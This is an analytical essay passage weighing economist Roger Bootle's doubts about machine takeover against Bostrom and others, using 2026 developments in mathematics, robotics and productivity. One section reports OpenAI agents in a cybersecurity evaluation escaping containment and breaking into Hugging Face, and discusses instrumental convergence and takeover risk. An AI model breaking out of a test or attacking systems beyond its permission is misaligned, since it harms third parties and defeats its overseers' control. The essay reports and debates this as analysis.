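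Bostrom gives no firm date for superintelligence. He rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and concluded from surveys of experts that human-level AI would probably arrive by the middle of this century. Fisher and Severini doubt that the surveys were much of an improvement. Only 31 per cent of the people invited to the more recent survey replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Many of them may already have absorbed Kurzweil's ideas. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* also finds the surveys unpersuasive, but adds that Bostrom's argument depends little on them. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would be as dangerous in 2150 as in 2050, although people would have had another century to prepare.

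### If the machines did take over

Bootle's view that a takeover is not inevitable conflicts with Vinge's and Kurzweil's views, but not with Bostrom's. As Fisher and Severini explain, Bostrom thought humanity could reach a "posthuman" state only if technological trends continued and superintelligence was feasible. He considered both conditions likely but not certain. He also allowed that people might deliberately build a superintelligence that values human welfare.

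The two men also agree that the outlook after a takeover could be very bad. Bootle expects people to keep some comparative advantage until robots can make and reproduce themselves at no cost. Machines that developed without human help could come close to that point, and most of the book's reassurance about jobs would then no longer apply. Comparative advantage also explains why a stronger party gains from trading with a weaker one, but not why it would trade if it could more easily take what it wants. In a footnote about the pi machine, Bostrom writes that human beings might be threats to it, and that "they certainly constitute physical resources".

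## What Bootle said after 2019, and what AI had done by December 2026

Since 2019 Bootle has continued to talk about AI, mostly about its effects on jobs and growth. In the January 2020 interview with Pillot de Chenecey in which he brought up Frankenstein, he also said AI posed "a very major threat" to privacy, which only the state could deal with. But he called proposals to ban or tax robots and AI "profoundly misguided". A ban is an obvious remedy for anyone who expects machines to escape human control, so that prospect seems to have had little influence on his policy views.

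Bootle's fullest later statement is the 2022 article in Finito World, which he wrote shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thought enthusiasts had massively exaggerated what robots could do. He chuckled at automatic passport gates, which need rows of officials to guide people through and more staff to take over when the gates fail. Factories had used robots for forty or fifty years, but robots still couldn't "plump a cushion or tie a shoelace". He admitted that these failings might be temporary, and put more weight on the "great jumps" that he thought only a human mind could make.

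He also argued that people want to deal with other people. No patient would simply say "Okay" if a robotic voice announced that a leg had to come off. This preference may well protect surgeons' jobs, but it would not restrain a machine acting against people's wishes, because such a machine would not need them as customers.

A year after ChatGPT appeared, Bootle was more impressed by AI but still doubted that it was close to matching people. In *The Economic Outlook*, a set of slides for a talk in November 2023, Bootle (2023) called AI a "transformative general technology" that would raise productivity after a delay. He expected routine mental jobs to disappear and many new jobs to involve dealing with people. But he asked whether AI was near "the peak of inflated expectations", and wrote that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were "nowhere close" to human-level AI. He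 also noted that investment in AI had been rising dramatically, but that the use of industrial robots had not grown exponentially.

In the same slides he treated war as a danger and AI as a source of growth. He saw a "high chance of military conflicts" and thought a nuclear war would do more damage than the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which changed the climate and caused famine. This fits his earlier view that some other catastrophe would probably destroy humanity before machines could. But he also asked how anyone could rationally assess the chances of a devastating war. If nobody can, he has no good basis for saying war is likely to come first.

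His firm has taken a similar line. After the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, Capital Economics' *Sunak's summit focus on AI's risks shouldn't detract from its economic potential* (2023) complained of a tendency to describe AI in "apocalyptic terms". It accepted that AI could help terrorists or people interfering in elections, but gave no reason for thinking an AI takeover unlikely. Capital Economics' profile page, *Roger Bootle*, lists him as an adviser, a non-executive director and a regular columnist for The Daily Telegraph. No column or article by him on superintelligence from after 2020 has been found. The closest is his remark about human-level AI in the 2023 slides.

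### Great jumps

Bootle's doubt that an AI could adequately assess the Black Death question is hard to test, because "adequately" is vague. Chace replied, "I bet he could if he really tried." A language model can now easily list the main considerations, such as higher wages for survivors, the weakening of serfdom, the massacres of Jews and the tens of millions of deaths. Deciding how much each should count is harder, and Oxford tutors would disagree about it. A fair test would be to have the tutors mark essays without knowing whether students or machines wrote them.

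The claim about great jumps is easier to check, because mathematics has famous problems that very able people had failed to solve for decades. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026.

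By July 2026 someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another polynomial map whenever its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. This determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) reverses it. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

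Finding a counterexample is much harder than checking a proposed one, which is largely calculation. There are infinitely many polynomial maps to try, so a practical search needs some way of picking out promising candidates, which most people would call insight in a human mathematician.

If a "great jump" means reaching a result that generations of experts had missed, computers can now make one, and Bootle was wrong. He could say he meant the experience of insight, which no proof can show a machine to have. But his claim would then be about what computers feel, not what they can do, and it would no longer imply that people have an advantage.

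A better defence is that people still choose many of the problems and work on them alongside the machines. Bootle wrote in his book that chess computers do better with human help, but Chace pointed out in 2019 that this had not been true for several years. The human contribution to a partnership can therefore disappear, although this may take much longer in mathematics, which is far broader than chess.

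Mathematics also suits machines unusually well. A proof is either right or wrong, so a developer can let a model make thousands of attempts and keep those that pass a check. No such check exists for an essay on the Black Death, or for much ordinary professional work. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of the kind of judgement that Bootle's Oxford question was meant to test.

### Cushions and shoelaces

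In September 2024, about two years after Bootle gave his shoelace example, Google DeepMind showed a two-armed robot tying a shoelace. The robot used a system called ALOHA Unleashed and had learned from demonstrations in which people steered its arms. This disproves Bootle's literal claim, but it was a laboratory result for a task that many six-year-olds can do, so it doesn't show that robots have anything like a person's general dexterity.

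Bootle said the "omni-capable robot" was a long way off. Such a robot would have to handle far more than one rehearsed task. Robots have done well in factories partly because managers can control which objects a robot handles and where those objects are. People do not usually arrange their homes that way, and soft things such as cushions and laces change shape when touched.

The shoelace example supports Chace, who wrote in 2019 that anyone watching Boston Dynamics' robots would not expect people to stay more dexterous than machines forever. Bootle gave an example of such a gap closing in his own article, where he recalled that translation apps had been "useless" when they first came out and were now "not bad".

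The remaining gap in dexterity between robots and people matters more for employment than for the fear of runaway machines. A plumber's job is safe as long as robots cannot do plumbing. But a machine that can write software, persuade people and pay them could do a good deal in the physical world without hands.

### The agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI had not meant them to attack a real company.

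This bears on Bootle's argument that machines are unlikely to take over because they are unlikely to become conscious. If he is right that today's machines feel nothing, a large group of unfeeling machines did something their makers did not want. If they do feel something, he was wrong about machine consciousness. Either way, he cannot rely on a lack of consciousness to keep machines obedient.

The break-in also fits Bostrom's account of why machines with very different goals might seek the same means to achieve them. Access to somebody else's systems could help an agent with almost any task, so an agent could break into Hugging Face without having the break-in as its final goal.

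The AI veteran Jerry Kaplan, interviewed by Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, discussed what that year's rogue-agent incidents did and didn't show, and still thought the "doomers" were wrong. One sceptical reading of the OpenAI incident is that it was an engineering failure. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so it is not very surprising that they hacked, and people had designed both the test and the containment that failed. On this view the remedy is better containment and better tests, as it would be after an industrial accident.

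That is a reasonable account of the cause, but it doesn't contradict Bostrom, who didn't think a machine had to rebel to be dangerous. He expected trouble from machines that pursued the goals people had given them by means people had not foreseen. The sceptic has a stronger case about scale. Breaking into one company's systems is far from gaining enough power to prevail against everybody else, and agents that break the rules of a test may have no plans beyond the test. The break-in is good evidence that capable machines can act against their makers' wishes, but it doesn't show whether they could keep control of anything once people tried to take it back.

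### Where the acceleration should show

Bootle's views on economics have held up better than his views on what machines cannot do. In 2023 he said that a new general technology takes time to have its full effect, and the productivity figures so far are consistent with that.

Productivity is an economy's output per hour of work, and its growth should be speeding up if technology were accelerating as Kurzweil described. US productivity grew at an annualised rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, which would double it in about 39 years. Taipei Times (2026) contrasted this growth with the AI industry's confidence and concluded that the economy "has not played along". In the late 1990s and early 2000s, when firms were adopting computers and the internet, productivity grew by about 3 per cent a year, which would double it in about 23 years.

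By contrast, a Bloomberg Businessweek article reproduced in the Bennett School's *How quickly will artificial intelligence reshape the US job market?* (2026) describes US productivity as having "accelerated noticeably" in recent years. The two accounts are compatible, since growth can pick up from a low rate and still be slower than in 2000. One quarter's figure is also a poor guide, because productivity rises temporarily when firms work their staff and machines harder. Neither account describes growth close to the 14 per cent a year that Kurzweil's doubling rule implied for 2021.

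In *Carl Benedikt Frey*, an interview by Partridge (2026), the Oxford economist argues that new technology does not necessarily boost productivity. Even a spectacular technology can have a modest effect. Suppose AI makes a tenth of all work ten times as efficient. The same output then takes 91 per cent of the hours, so output per hour rises by about 10 per cent. Spread over ten years, that adds just under 1 percentage point a year. If AI did that tenth of the work instantly, the gain would still be only about 1.1 points a year, because the other nine tenths would still take people as long as before.

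Official and private forecasts are about this size. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's budget watchdog, thinks AI could raise annual productivity growth by up to 0.8 percentage points within ten years, mostly in the second half of that period, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). In its 2023 article, Capital Economics put the figure at up to 1.5 points a year in the decade after widespread adoption, and expected most of the gain in the 2030s. Adding 1.5 points to the recent American rate would give 3.3 per cent, only slightly faster than during the computer boom.

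Some people worry instead that AI will transform the economy too quickly. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published a scenario in which AI worked so well that displaced office workers stopped spending and the economy collapsed. Capital Economics' chief economist, Shearing (2026), replied in *On that AI "doom loop"* much as Bootle might have done. He pointed out that when AI replaces a travel agency, the agency loses revenue but its customers save money they can spend elsewhere. He accepted that demand could fall if a few technology firms made most of the profits and saved them. Governments could then tax those profits and spend the money. This is a good answer to Citrini, but Shearing assumes, as Bootle does in most of *The AI Economy*, that governments will still be in charge.

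Slow productivity growth is strong evidence against Kurzweil, who predicted rapid growth across the whole economy, but much weaker evidence against Good and Bostrom. AI laboratories employ a tiny share of the workforce, so machines could take over much of the research there and improve a great deal before the national accounts showed any change. An economist who wanted to find out whether an intelligence explosion was starting would have to measure how quickly AI research was advancing and how much of it machines were doing.
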